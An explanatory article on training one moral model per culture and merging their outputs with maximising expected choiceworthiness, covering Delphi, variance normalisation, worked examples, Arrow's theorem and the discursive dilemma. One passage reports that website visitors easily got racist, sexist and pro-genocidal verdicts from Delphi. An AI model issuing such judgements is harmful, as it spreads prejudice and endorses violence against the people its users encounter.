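# Combining the outputs of several moral models to reflect cultural diversity in AI

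## The proposal to train one moral model per culture

A moral model is an AI system that takes a description of an action and returns a moral judgement of it as a label (such as "wrong"), a score, or a short text. People in different societies disagree about many moral questions, so a model trained on examples from one society will give every user judgements that reflect that society's views. One proposed remedy is to train a separate model for each culture and then combine their outputs with an aggregation rule, a formal procedure that turns several judgements into one.

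In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, a 2023 workshop paper, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki briefly suggest training one moral model per culture and combining the outputs. They had built three models, each trained to judge by one ethical theory: utilitarianism, which ranks acts by the well-being they produce; deontology, which starts from duties; and virtue ethics, which starts from character. They combined these with a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the models' scores. One advantage they noted is that MEC can also combine models that aren't based on ethical theories. Anyone who wants to reflect cultural diversity, they wrote, "can create a Delphi-like model for each culture" and use MEC to aggregate the outputs. They had not trained any such culture models but said they planned to.

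### Delphi

The intended template was Delphi, which was already well known and somewhat notorious. The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021, alongside the preprint *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave a revised account in a journal. A user types in a situation, a statement or a question, and Delphi returns a short verdict. Small changes of context can alter the verdict. For example, Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

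Delphi's makers started with T5, a general language model from Google with 11 billion parameters. They then trained it in everyday reasoning, because judging whether to let a child touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that the child could get a shock. Finally, they trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations drawn from four older datasets, with about 1.5 million coming from one of them, Social Chemistry. On items held back from training, Delphi's answers matched the human labels 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 without examples. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples and 82.8 per cent with examples in its prompt. Those GPT models are now several generations old, and the test favoured Delphi because the held-back labels came from the same sources as its training data.

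Jiang and colleagues trace the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed collecting many people's judgements on many cases and looking for underlying patterns. They chose to learn from examples partly because AI systems apply abstract rules badly and partly because a large body of other people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They aim to capture commonsense morality, the judgements that ordinary people in a society make without appealing to a theory.

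Jiang and colleagues themselves report that the judgements came primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) had already made this criticism of the preprint in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They traced the judgements to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and found that the workers were overwhelmingly white and American where the source datasets gave demographic details. The situations also had a narrow origin. Every dataset took some or all of its situations from Reddit, and a single Reddit forum, where users ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, supplied all or much of three datasets.

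Talat and colleagues explain why better training would not remove the difficulty. Training adjusts the model to make *p(j | s)*, the probability it assigns to a recorded judgement *j* given a description *s* of the situation, as high as possible across the dataset. Even if training succeeds completely, the model can be expected only to reproduce roughly the spread of answers one would get by polling the same population at the same time.

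The journal article largely concedes this. It presents Delphi as a predictor of the moral judgements of US participants, and it reports patchy results elsewhere. Delphi rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, as its makers wanted. But it also rated eating with the left hand as normal in India or Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive. In a separate test, the team combined 38 statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to make over 8,000 sentences, and counted every failure to affirm a right as an error. Delphi erred on 1.3 per cent of them, most often when the sentence concerned poor or homeless people or people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East.

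A population can also be narrow in ways that have little to do with nationality. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15,000, or even $15 million, on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, and gave a negative verdict only at $15 billion. Visitors to the website also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi, and the institute added a disclaimer within days.

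One can read the argument about polling as a reason to train a separate moral model for each culture, since a model can at best imitate the people who supplied its data. Talat and colleagues would reject this proposal. They hold that a system which issues moral judgements is prescribing, whatever its makers intend, and that conflicting judgements, though good data for describing a society, become contradictions in a prescription. Separate models would remove some of those contradictions from the training data, but the aggregation rule would still have to deal with them when combining the models' outputs.

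They also object to averaging itself. When visitors to a fair guess the weight of an ox, the average guess lands close to the truth, because the ox has a weight. The average moral view can't be checked against a measurement, and it may simply be the prejudice of the majority. They give the example of hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. The objection applies to the proposal twice, since each culture model averages over the members of its culture and the aggregation rule then averages over cultures.

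### Moral uncertainty

MEC addresses a philosophical problem called moral uncertainty and was not designed with cultures in mind. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right that would remain even if all the facts were known. LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of a technology that would let additional people live on another planet, with slightly less well-being than people on Earth. With invented numbers, if five billion people with a well-being of 9 each join ten billion at 10, total well-being rises from 100 billion to 145 billion, but the average falls from 10 to about 9.7. A utilitarian who counts the total approves, while one who counts the average disapproves. Both have the numbers right, but someone who cannot tell which theory is correct still has to decide about the technology.

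Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that designers should build this kind of uncertainty into machines instead of settling on one theory beforehand. Takeshita and colleagues adopt two of his reasons. The first is that engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree about morality find it hard to cooperate, and their disagreement can harden into an ideological conflict. The second is that when opinion is widely divided among theories, any single theory is unlikely to be the right one. If three theories are equally likely to be true, a machine that follows one of them has a two in three chance of following a false one.

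A false theory can still give the right answer, which weakens that second reason. Utilitarians and deontologists, for example, both condemn most thefts. The argument has force in dilemmas and political controversies, where the theories disagree, but Takeshita and colleagues point out that training on ordinary people's judgements is unlikely to resolve those cases either. This makes a rule that takes every theory into account appealing. Each theory is assigned a credence, the probability that it is true. Each option has a choiceworthiness under each theory, a number or a rank for how strongly the theory favours it. MEC puts these scores on a common scale and adds them up, weighted by credence.

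Replacing moral theories with cultures changes the case for combining models as well as the inputs. Bogosian's practical reason still applies quite well, since governments and developers that will never agree on a morality might still agree on a procedure. The argument from the odds applies only if one thinks that some culture's morality is the correct one but is unsure which. If the aim is instead to give every culture a fair say, the number attached to each model is its share of influence over the result, rather than the probability that it is correct. A survey of philosophers lends at least some support to a set of credences in moral theories, and Takeshita and colleagues cited one when they treated their three theories equally. It is hard to see what would similarly support a set of weights for cultures. Cultures could be weighted equally or by population, with very different results,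 and the 2023 suggestion does not specify which to use.

Two years earlier, *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) had similarly adapted the philosophical framework for moral uncertainty from differences between theories to observed differences between people within a society. It uses a latent class choice model, a statistical technique that sorts people into a few classes according to their choices. These classes have distinct moral preferences and come from the data, whereas a designer who trains one model per culture has to define the cultures first.

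### Train, combine, evaluate

The proposal has three parts. First, a developer collects moral judgements within each culture and trains a culture model on them. An aggregation rule, here MEC, then combines the models' scores for the options into one ranking. Finally, someone has to evaluate the result.

Training a model for each culture may take less data than the size of the Norm Bank suggests. Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy with only 0.1 per cent of its training examples, or fewer than two thousand judgements. A modest research project in almost any country could collect that many. However, those examples were English descriptions labelled by mostly American workers, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would perform for a culture that rarely appeared in its underlying language model's training text.

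Takeshita and colleagues acknowledged that the last part of their proposal, reflecting each culture's morality without an ethical theory, "makes evaluation difficult". Researchers can check a utilitarian model because every question has an answer that is correct by utilitarian standards, but commonsense morality offers no such standard where people disagree.

The paper prefers moral theories to Delphi's approach because commonsense morality may be wrong, and a model trained on it is conservative and cannot correct it. The same concern applies to each culture's model, but the paper does not discuss this. Combining the models might cancel an error peculiar to one society, but it would not correct an error that most societies share. Slavery, for example, which Talat and colleagues cite as a practice whose defence now looks unacceptable, was once accepted very widely.

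### Separate models under a common limit

The internet forum post *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* proposes a related scheme based on federated fine-tuning, in which feedback from many users continually adjusts some of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the provider receives only anonymous updates. Different communities would update different copies, so models with distinct norms could emerge. To keep an extremist group from producing an extremist model, every copy would also receive some feedback from humanity as a whole. A community's model could then strongly endorse that community's religious observances without treating them as universal, and it might be hard to get the model to endorse terrorism or genocide.

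In this design, each community keeps its own model, and the models' answers are never merged. During training, feedback from humanity as a whole limits how far any model can drift. No single output has to represent everyone, but somebody still has to decide how to combine feedback from all of humanity and how much weight to give it relative to the community's own.

The author presents the proposal as a non-expert's rough notes, does not claim that any of the benefits are established, and spends more of the post on the dangers than on the design. The main fear is that a model trained on social approval will come to treat popularity as truth and pressure people who think differently. For example, a vegetarian in a world where 90 per cent of people accept eating meat should be able to reason from her own premise without the model reopening the debate each time. The author tentatively proposes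 to reward habits, such as flagging a claim as controversial or stating the opposing view well, rather than the content of beliefs.

A reader replied that it may not be necessary to train and combine moral models for different cultures. The reader argued that nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be very bad and that fairness is desirable, and that AI systems aligned to these shared values, and otherwise honest and law-abiding, would already be much safer. The author agreed with this strategy but argued that widely shared values are still a particular set that excludes others, even if few people hold the excluded values, and that supporters of the strategy should say so openly.

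### Three kinds of pluralism

MEC and the forum scheme have different aims, though "respecting diversity" describes both. Researchers commonly distinguish these aims with three terms from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Overton pluralism means that a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views a public considers acceptable. Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

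In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate the differences by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton model would set out the defensible positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or leave things as they are. A steerable model told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility would reason from that priority. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over the three positions, a distributional model would reproduce those shares.

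MEC's combined output fits none of these descriptions because it is a single ranking with one option at the top. Wu and Bodhwani allow that merging judgements can be useful when a system must choose an action, which is the situation MEC is for. A developer could still keep the culture models separate. Showing their answers side by side would serve the Overton aim, and letting the user pick a model would serve the steerable one. Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model, with probability proportional to its culture's population, would come close to the distributional aim, provided that every model reproduced the disagreements within its culture and not just the majority view.

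## How the combining rule works, step by step

Most of the MEC procedure is needed because moral theories don't all score options in the same units, and some only rank the options. If they all used the same units, MEC would take one line of arithmetic. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord worked out how to combine such theories. Takeshita and colleagues followed Bogosian's version of the method and set it out for AI models in four steps.

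### The four steps

In the formulas, Cᵢ is the credence in theory *i*, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness that theory *i* gives to option A.

Step 1 merges theories whose scores are comparable, meaning that a difference of one unit matters equally on each. Two versions of utilitarianism that disagree only about whether animals count might qualify, since both measure well-being. If *m* theories are comparable, their credence-weighted average replaces them:

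CWₖ(A) = [C₁ CW₁(A) + … + Cₘ CWₘ(A)] / (C₁ + … + Cₘ)

The merged theory K carries the credence of all its members together, C₁ + … + Cₘ.

Step 2 turns rankings into numbers. A deontological theory may rank lying below silence without implying how much worse it is. For a theory of this kind, MEC uses a Borda score, named after a voting method:

Bᵢ(A) = (number of options ranked below A) − (number of options ranked above A)

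With three options and no ties, the scores are 2, 0 and −2, from best to worst. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot if she acquits him. She has 35 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory that ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal third. She has 34 per cent credence in a version of commonsense morality that ranks a retrial first, acquittal second and conviction third, and 31 per cent in a deontological theory that ranks acquittal first, a retrial second and conviction third. Conviction is the option most likely to be best, but the other two theories rank it last. A retrial has the highest weighted Borda total, at 0.68, compared with −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction.

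Voting theorists often prefer methods that elect any option that beats every other option head to head. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject these methods because, under all of them, raising the credence of a theory can make the outcome worse by that theory's own standard. The Borda rule avoids this, but its winner can change when one option is split into two equivalent ones. In their example, someone can let a runaway train kill five people, flick a switch so that it kills one, or push a man in front of it. With the credences they use, flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 50 points to 40. If the switch can move left or right with the same effect, and each direction is listed as a separate option, doing nothing wins by 60 to 50.

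Their remedy is to give each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size. Tarsney (2019) doubts that there is a natural way to assign these sizes. He also objects that using Borda scores means treating a bare ranking as if it contained quantities. The formula in the 2023 paper doesn't use sizes and counts every option once, so the result can depend on how a developer divides up the options.

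Step 3 divides each theory's scores, or its Borda scores, by their standard deviation σᵢ:

Nᵢ(A) = CWᵢ(A) / σᵢ

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. Calculating it means taking each score's distance from the mean, squaring the distances, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A theory that scores every option equally has a standard deviation of zero, so the rule leaves its scores unchanged, and they don't affect the ranking.

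Step 4 adds up the normalised scores, weighted by credence, and the option with the highest total wins:

E(A) = C₁ N₁(A) + … + Cₙ Nₙ(A)

### Why divide by the standard deviation

Without step 3, a theory could gain influence just because its numbers are bigger. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate this with "utils" and "micro-utils". If one theory measures value in utils and another in millionths of a util, the second theory's numbers are a million times larger, and it will decide nearly everything.

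Several other methods would put the scores on a common scale. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range, so that the best option is equally good on each theory and the worst is equally bad. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord test this idea with an imaginary person, Sophie. She has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than saving ten billion lives and nothing is worse than forcing ten billion people to live in agony. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong, and almost every act is either entirely fine or as wrong as an act can be. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have equal ranges across all possible decisions, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as the agony of ten billion people is on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore has to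 tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 per cent.

Equalising the standard deviation largely avoids this. The absolutist theory puts nearly all its options at the two extremes, so its scores have a large standard deviation for their range, and dividing by it shrinks them. The utilitarian theory puts most everyday options close together and only a few at the extremes, so its scores shrink less.

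The book also offers two general arguments, both relying on proofs by Owen Cotton-Barratt. They start from the principle of "equal say", which holds that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence. The geometric argument treats a theory's scores for *n* options as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Theories that score all options equally have no influence, and they lie along a diagonal line. The further a theory lies from that line, the more it can affect the result. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so giving each theory the same standard deviation puts them all at the same distance.

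The other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we don't know how credence will be divided among the theories, and we then raise one theory's credence very slightly. The decision should improve, by that theory's own standard, by the same amount whichever theory receives the increase. Only normalising by variance (the square of the standard deviation) achieves this.

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes an alternative to variance normalisation in which every theory gets the same total choiceworthiness to distribute. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend variance normalisation only for theories that cannot be compared. Where there is a fact about how much more is at stake according to one theory than another, they think the calculation should reflect it.

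One must also decide which options to include when calculating the standard deviation. Bogosian recommended a large representative set of actions, so that a machine could tell whether a decision was important or trivial under each theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer to use only the available options, because nobody can work out where an option ranks among all conceivable ones. Takeshita and colleagues did the same, since representative actions are hard to select. Restricting the calculation to available options makes every decision count as equally important under every theory. Ecoffet and Lehman, who applied variance normalisation to agents that learn by trial and error, averaged the variance over all the situations an agent might meet, so one situation can matter more than another under the same theory.

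### The 2023 experiment

Takeshita and colleagues built their three theory models from DeBERTa-v3, a Microsoft language model much smaller than Delphi. They trained the models on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue sections of ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. They based their equal credences on a survey of philosophers in which 32 per cent favoured consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), 31 per cent deontology and 37 per cent virtue ethics.

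The three models produced different kinds of score. The utilitarian model gave a number for well-being. The deontology model took the words "I am a human" together with an action and gave the probability that the action was permissible. The virtue model chose the most likely trait from a list of 695 character words, and its score was how positive or negative that word is in a sentiment dictionary. Because these scores are on different scales, they would need to be normalised before being added together.

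The team then tested the models on short items from the commonsense section of ETHICS, which none of them had trained on.

| Model | Accuracy on commonsense items (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 |
| Deontology model | 71.5 |
| Utilitarian model | 76.5 |
| Virtue model | 77.1 |
| All three combined by MEC | 82.3 |

The combination beat the best single model by about five percentage points, but this is weak evidence for MEC in particular. Pooling several imperfect predictors usually improves accuracy, whatever they predict. If the three models made their errors independently, a majority vote among them would be right about 84 per cent of the time. Their errors probably overlap, so a real vote would do somewhat worse. The paper doesn't compare MEC with a vote or a plain average. The test also involved some commonsense training, because the team used 1,000 commonsense items to set the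 utilitarian model's cut-off between right and wrong.

The training dataset, ETHICS, also has problems. The people who labelled it were not specialists in ethics, and for the utilitarian section they judged only the well-being of the person in the sentence, whereas a utilitarian would count everyone affected. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge both points but used ETHICS because they knew of no other dataset based on ethical theories.

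In a second test, three Japanese PhD students in philosophy looked at 20 pairs of sentences from the commonsense section. They couldn't judge four pairs because the sentences gave too little context. On the remaining 16, MEC's output agreed with their moral judgement in 14 cases and Delphi's in 13. This difference is almost no evidence that MEC does better, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for 14 out of 16 runs from about 62 to 98 per cent, which easily includes Delphi's 81 per cent. The sample contained no moral dilemmas, and the dataset leaves out politically divisive topics. The theories would disagree most in those cases, and a rule for combining them would matter there.

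The students' comments are more informative than their scores. Two of the three preferred a single verdict, like Delphi's, to a ranking of options. All three thought neither system would help an expert, and two thought neither would help a non-expert, because neither gives reasons. Takeshita and colleagues had expected the separate outputs of the three theory models to work as a kind of explanation, but concluded that they did not. Users would probably have the same complaint if they were shown what each culture's model returned.

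### An example with three cultures

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule would treat culture models. Models trained on cultures P, Q and R each score three options, x, y and z, from 0 to 1. The normalised scores in the table also have each model's mean subtracted, which makes them easier to read and doesn't change the final ranking.

| Model | x | y | z | Standard deviation | x normalised | y normalised | z normalised |
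|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.245 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0.00 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.024 | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0.00 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.059 | −0.34 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| Sum | 1.90 | 1.46 | 1.59 | | −0.34 | 1.36 | −1.02 |

Option x has the highest raw sum because P's scores are far apart and the others' are close together. After normalisation with equal weights, y wins. Q's gap of 0.06 between x and y now counts as much as P's gap of 0.60, so the two cancel out and R's scores determine the result. If the weights instead follow population, with 60 per cent for P, 25 per cent for Q and 15 per cent for R, the totals are 0.38 for x, −0.22 for y and −0.15 for z, so x wins again.

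The result also depends on how the scores are normalised. With equal weights, rescaling each model's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1 makes y win. Dividing each model's scores by their total, a simple way to give every model the same sum, makes x win.

Now suppose that Q and R both give z a very low score of 0.10, while all the other scores stay the same. With normalisation and equal weights, the totals become 2.24 for x, 0.55 for y and −2.79 for z, so x wins. Since z comes last by a wide margin, a developer might reasonably delete it from the list. But y then wins, even though the original scores for x and y haven't changed.

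The low score for z stretches the spread of Q's and R's scores. Dividing by this larger spread shrinks the gap between x and y to 0.29 for Q and 0.46 for R, while P's gap remains 2.45. P therefore outweighs the other two. Once z is gone, each model has only two scores, *a* and *b*. Their mean lies halfway between them, so each score is |*a* − *b*|/2 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also |*a* − *b*|/2. The normalised gap is

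|*a* − *b*| / (|*a* − *b*|/2) = 2

whatever *a* and *b* were. Each model that prefers x adds twice its weight to x's lead, and each model that prefers y subtracts twice its weight. The rule has become a weighted majority vote, which y wins by two to one. Under the population weights, P would win every choice between two options on its own, however slight its preference and however strongly Q and R objected.

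The team's way of calculating the standard deviation implies that each pair of sentences in the test with the PhD students formed its own list of options. If so, MEC with equal credences was just a majority vote among the three theory models whenever each model scored one sentence above the other, and the elaborate part of the rule had no effect on the ranking.

Removing a losing option can change the winner. In an example from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord that uses Borda scores, a manager should hire candidate C when A, B and C apply, but B if A drops out. They accept this result, though without much confidence. One reason is that the flaw matters in elections mainly because it lets voters gain by misreporting their preferences, which can't happen with moral theories.

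People who provide the training data for a culture model can manipulate the result by misreporting their views. In the example where Q and R dislike z, suppose Q's contributors hide their dislike and score z at 0.53. The totals become 0.46 for x and 0.93 for y, so y wins, which is what Q wanted. Had they reported their dislike honestly, they would have lost influence over the choice that mattered. A community would need to understand the rule to exploit it, but governments or advocacy groups with an interest in the result could hire someone who does.

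Calculating each model's standard deviation over a fixed set of questions, as Bogosian suggested, would solve the problem of deleted options, because removing z would no longer change the scale for x and y. It would also let a model's scores differ more on some decisions than on others. But someone would have to choose the questions. If a culture has strong views on many of them, its model gets a large standard deviation and therefore less influence on each. Ecoffet and Lehman's averaging over situations similarly depends on which situations are included, and even with it they found variance normalisation less resistant to irrelevant options than a rival method that gives each theory a fixed budget of votes. Arrow's impossibility theorem suggests that any such rule will have some flaw.

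### From credence to weight

A culture's weight is only a share of influence, so no evidence about morality could show that 60 per cent for P is wrong. This is unlike a person's credence in utilitarianism, which can be mistakenly high even if nobody can prove it. Population figures can show what share of people belong to P, but not that influence should be proportional to population.

AI researchers had already taken some steps in this direction. Ecoffet and Lehman let a designer base the credences on her own beliefs or on a survey of the people affected. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) treat a credence as a proxy for the share of people who support a theory and list several earlier papers that used moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups.

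They also argue that these shares should change with the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need if a blockade continues. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict whether the blockade will continue, so its utilitarian calculation about the insulin is unreliable. They would therefore lower the credence of utilitarianism for that option, even if most people are utilitarians.

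When weights differ between options, the combined score can favor an option that every theory scores lower. Suppose one theory scores options A and B at 10 and 8, and another scores them at 2 and 1. With equal credences for B, its total is 4.5. With credences of 0.1 and 0.9 for A, its total is only 2.8, so B wins even though both theories score A higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules, including MEC, can fail in this way. They regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't necessarily consider it a defect.

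A developer might similarly want to lower a culture's weight on questions where its model is unreliable. But models tend to be unreliable where there is little training data, so the cultures with the least data would also lose influence, and their members could object. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord make the related point that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. They use "equal say" to avoid bias when theories can't be compared. Applied to cultures, it becomes a claim about fairness to people. This gives it more moral force but also makes it easier to dispute, since equal say for cultures of different sizes means unequal say for their members.

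The scores also change meaning. Takeshita and colleagues warn that the probability a classifier gives for a label "is not a choiceworthiness itself". A model could give a 99 per cent probability that people in its culture call queue-jumping wrong, and 55 per cent that they call abortion wrong. The second number is lower because people disagree about abortion, but those who object to it may consider it far worse than queue-jumping. The warning applies especially to culture models, because a model trained on labels learns mostly how common a judgement is, so a question that bitterly divides a society can produce a score near the middle.

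Q's scores in the example range only from 0.50 to 0.56, perhaps because people in Q care little which option is chosen, or because they care a great deal but are evenly split. The model may also have had too little training to tell the options apart. MEC treats these cases alike and stretches the 0.06 gap to 2.45, so noise from a badly trained model can get the same influence as a firm conviction in P. Takeshita and colleagues mention the alternative of applying a threshold, so that any two actions with a probability above 0.5 get the same label and count as tied. This removes some noise, but also any real difference between a minor wrong and a grave one.

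Finally, a developer has to decide whether the scores of different culture models are comparable. Scores from different moral theories often aren't. Even utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the well-being of the worse off, have no obvious common unit. Culture models look more alike, because a developer can build them all from the same language model and train them with the same questions and scale. Even so, a score of 0.6 may not mean the same in each, because people in Q might avoid extreme ratings out of politeness rather than because they feel less strongly. If the developer treats the scores as comparable, step 1 merges all the models and x wins in the original example with equal weights. If not, step 3 normalises them separately and y wins. y also wins if the developer treats the scores only as rankings.

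Merging only some of the models can go wrong in another way. A case that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use against a different multi-stage procedure also causes trouble for the formula in the 2023 paper. Suppose one culture's model has 4/9 of the weight and ranks three options A, B, C. A second, with 2/9, scores them 20, 10 and 0, and a third, with 3/9, scores them 0, 10 and 20. If a developer considers only the last two comparable, step 1 merges them into scores of 8, 10 and 12. These scores are close together because the two models nearly cancel out. Step 3 then divides the merged scores by their small standard deviation, which increases their spread to the standard size, and they carry 5/9 of the weight. C wins, although cultures with two thirds of the weight put A first. If the developer had normalised all three models separately, A would have won.

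The book's version avoids this result by measuring the spread of the comparable theories' scores before averaging them. With the 2023 formula, a developer could decide the outcome just by classing two neighbouring cultures as comparable.

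## What theorems show about combining moral judgements

Some of these faults come from the 2023 formula, and a better formula would remove them. Others affect every rule of a certain kind. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, helps distinguish the two. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply it by treating each moral theory as a voter whose vote is weighted by the credence given to that theory. The comparison with voters fits culture models more closely, because each one represents actual people.

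### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the field's best-known result in 1950. It concerns rules that take a ranking of the options from each voter and return one collective ranking. Arrow set four conditions:

- For every possible combination of rankings, the rule returns a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking. This is the weak Pareto principle, or unanimity.
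- The collective order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B, and not on where they put C. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No voter is a dictator, whose ranking always prevails whatever the others submit.

With at least three options and two voters, no rule meets all four.

Majority voting on each pair of options, for instance, fails the first condition. In MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's hiring case, the manager has 30 per cent credence in a view that ranks the candidates A, B, C, 30 per cent in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40 per cent in one that ranks them C, A, B. So A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30.

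MEC gives up independence instead. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that it keeps unanimity, because if every theory scores A above B, every term in A's weighted sum is larger than the matching term in B's. They also built a simulation that shows the effect of losing independence. An agent can let a runaway trolley hit several people or divert it so that it hits one. With ten people on the main track, utilitarianism scores doing nothing −10 and diverting −1. Deontology scores them 0 and −1, because here it counts only harm that the agent causes. With these two options, MEC diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has more than 50 per cent credence. Adding a "doomsday" button, which utilitarianism scores −300 and deontology −10, raises that threshold to about 77 per cent by the 2023 formula, even though neither theory would ever favour the button. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents shifted in the same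 direction, from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

Scores carry more information than rankings, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using them avoids Arrow's theorem only if they are comparable between voters. Adding up comparable scores meets all of Arrow's conditions, because the totals for A and B depend only on the scores for A and B. If the scores share neither a unit nor a zero point, the impossibility returns. Step 1 of MEC, which averages comparable scores, therefore escapes the theorem, but step 3, which normalises the rest, does not. Normalising over Bogosian's fixed set of questions doesn't escape it either, because if people in one culture come to feel more strongly about a reference question on divorce, for example, their model loses influence over unrelated questions.

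### Verdicts that contradict their reasons

Arrow's theorem is about ranking options. A moral model might also return reasons, and combining those raises a separate problem, the discursive dilemma. Suppose a doctor hides a terminal diagnosis from an elderly patient because her family asked him to. Three culture models all accept that he acts wrongly if and only if his silence deceives her and her family has no right to decide for her, but they disagree about those two premises.

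| Model | His silence deceives her | Her family has no right to decide | He acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q | Yes | No | No |
| R | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules have the same problem. No rule can accept every consistent combination of judgements, treat all voters equally, decide each proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone, and always return a complete and consistent set of judgements. A developer has to relax one of these conditions. She could combine the judgements on the premises and derive the conclusion, but the system would then condemn the doctor although two of the three cultures would not. Or she could combine only the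 conclusions and do without collective reasons. MEC combines only conclusions, since it receives only scores for options. This is a drawback, as the philosophy students who tried the 2023 system found it unhelpful precisely because it gave no reasons.

If three models answered the two premises at random, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9 per cent, would produce the contradiction. With many models, the figure rises towards 25 per cent. Real cultures don't answer at random, so these figures show only that the contradiction is not extremely unusual.

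Averaging degrees of belief helps a little. If the models return probabilities of 1 for yes and 0 for no, the averages are 0.67 for each premise and 0.33 for the conclusion, and one person could hold those three beliefs without contradiction. But the inconsistency returns when the system converts every number above 0.5 into a "yes", and users seem to want a plain verdict.

### Splitting a culture in two

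There is no agreed list of the world's cultures, so a developer has to decide whether Scandinavia, for example, needs one model or three. If every model has the same weight, that decision can determine the result. In the earlier example with cultures P, Q and R, option y won under equal weights, but x wins by 0.88 to 0.13 if two identical copies replace P.

Weights based on population avoid this, but only if the two halves of P agree. Each half has half of P's weight, so two halves that agree add exactly what P added before. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of P's people favour x over y and the rest favour y. A single model for P might score x at 0.6 and y at 0.4. Normalisation stretches that gap to the standard size, so all of P's weight goes to x. If each camp has its own model, the camps mostly cancel out, and x gains only 60 − 40 = 20 per cent of P's weight. P therefore has five times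 as much influence on this choice when a single model represents the whole country.

If cultures rather than people are to have equal weight, near-identical models have to share one culture's weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) shows how to do this for benchmarks, the collections of tests researchers use to compare AI models, so that a batch of similar tests doesn't dominate the overall score. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the method to any measure of distance, mainly for dealing with fake social-media campaigns. Neither paper discusses cultures, but the mathematics applies to culture models if someone supplies a distance between them.

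In its simplest form, the method groups equivalent items, gives each group the same total weight, and divides that weight equally among the group's members. For example, with one model each for Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Japan, Scandinavia has 75 per cent of the weight if every model counts equally, but 50 per cent if the three Scandinavian models form one group. Weighting by population would give it about 15 per cent.

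Since similarity is a matter of degree, Berriaud and colleagues average the weights over many cut-off distances. They prove that when an attacker adds near-copies, the campaign's total share stays below a bound that depends on how far apart the copies are, not on how many there are. The attacker can exceed this bound only by producing messages that really differ.

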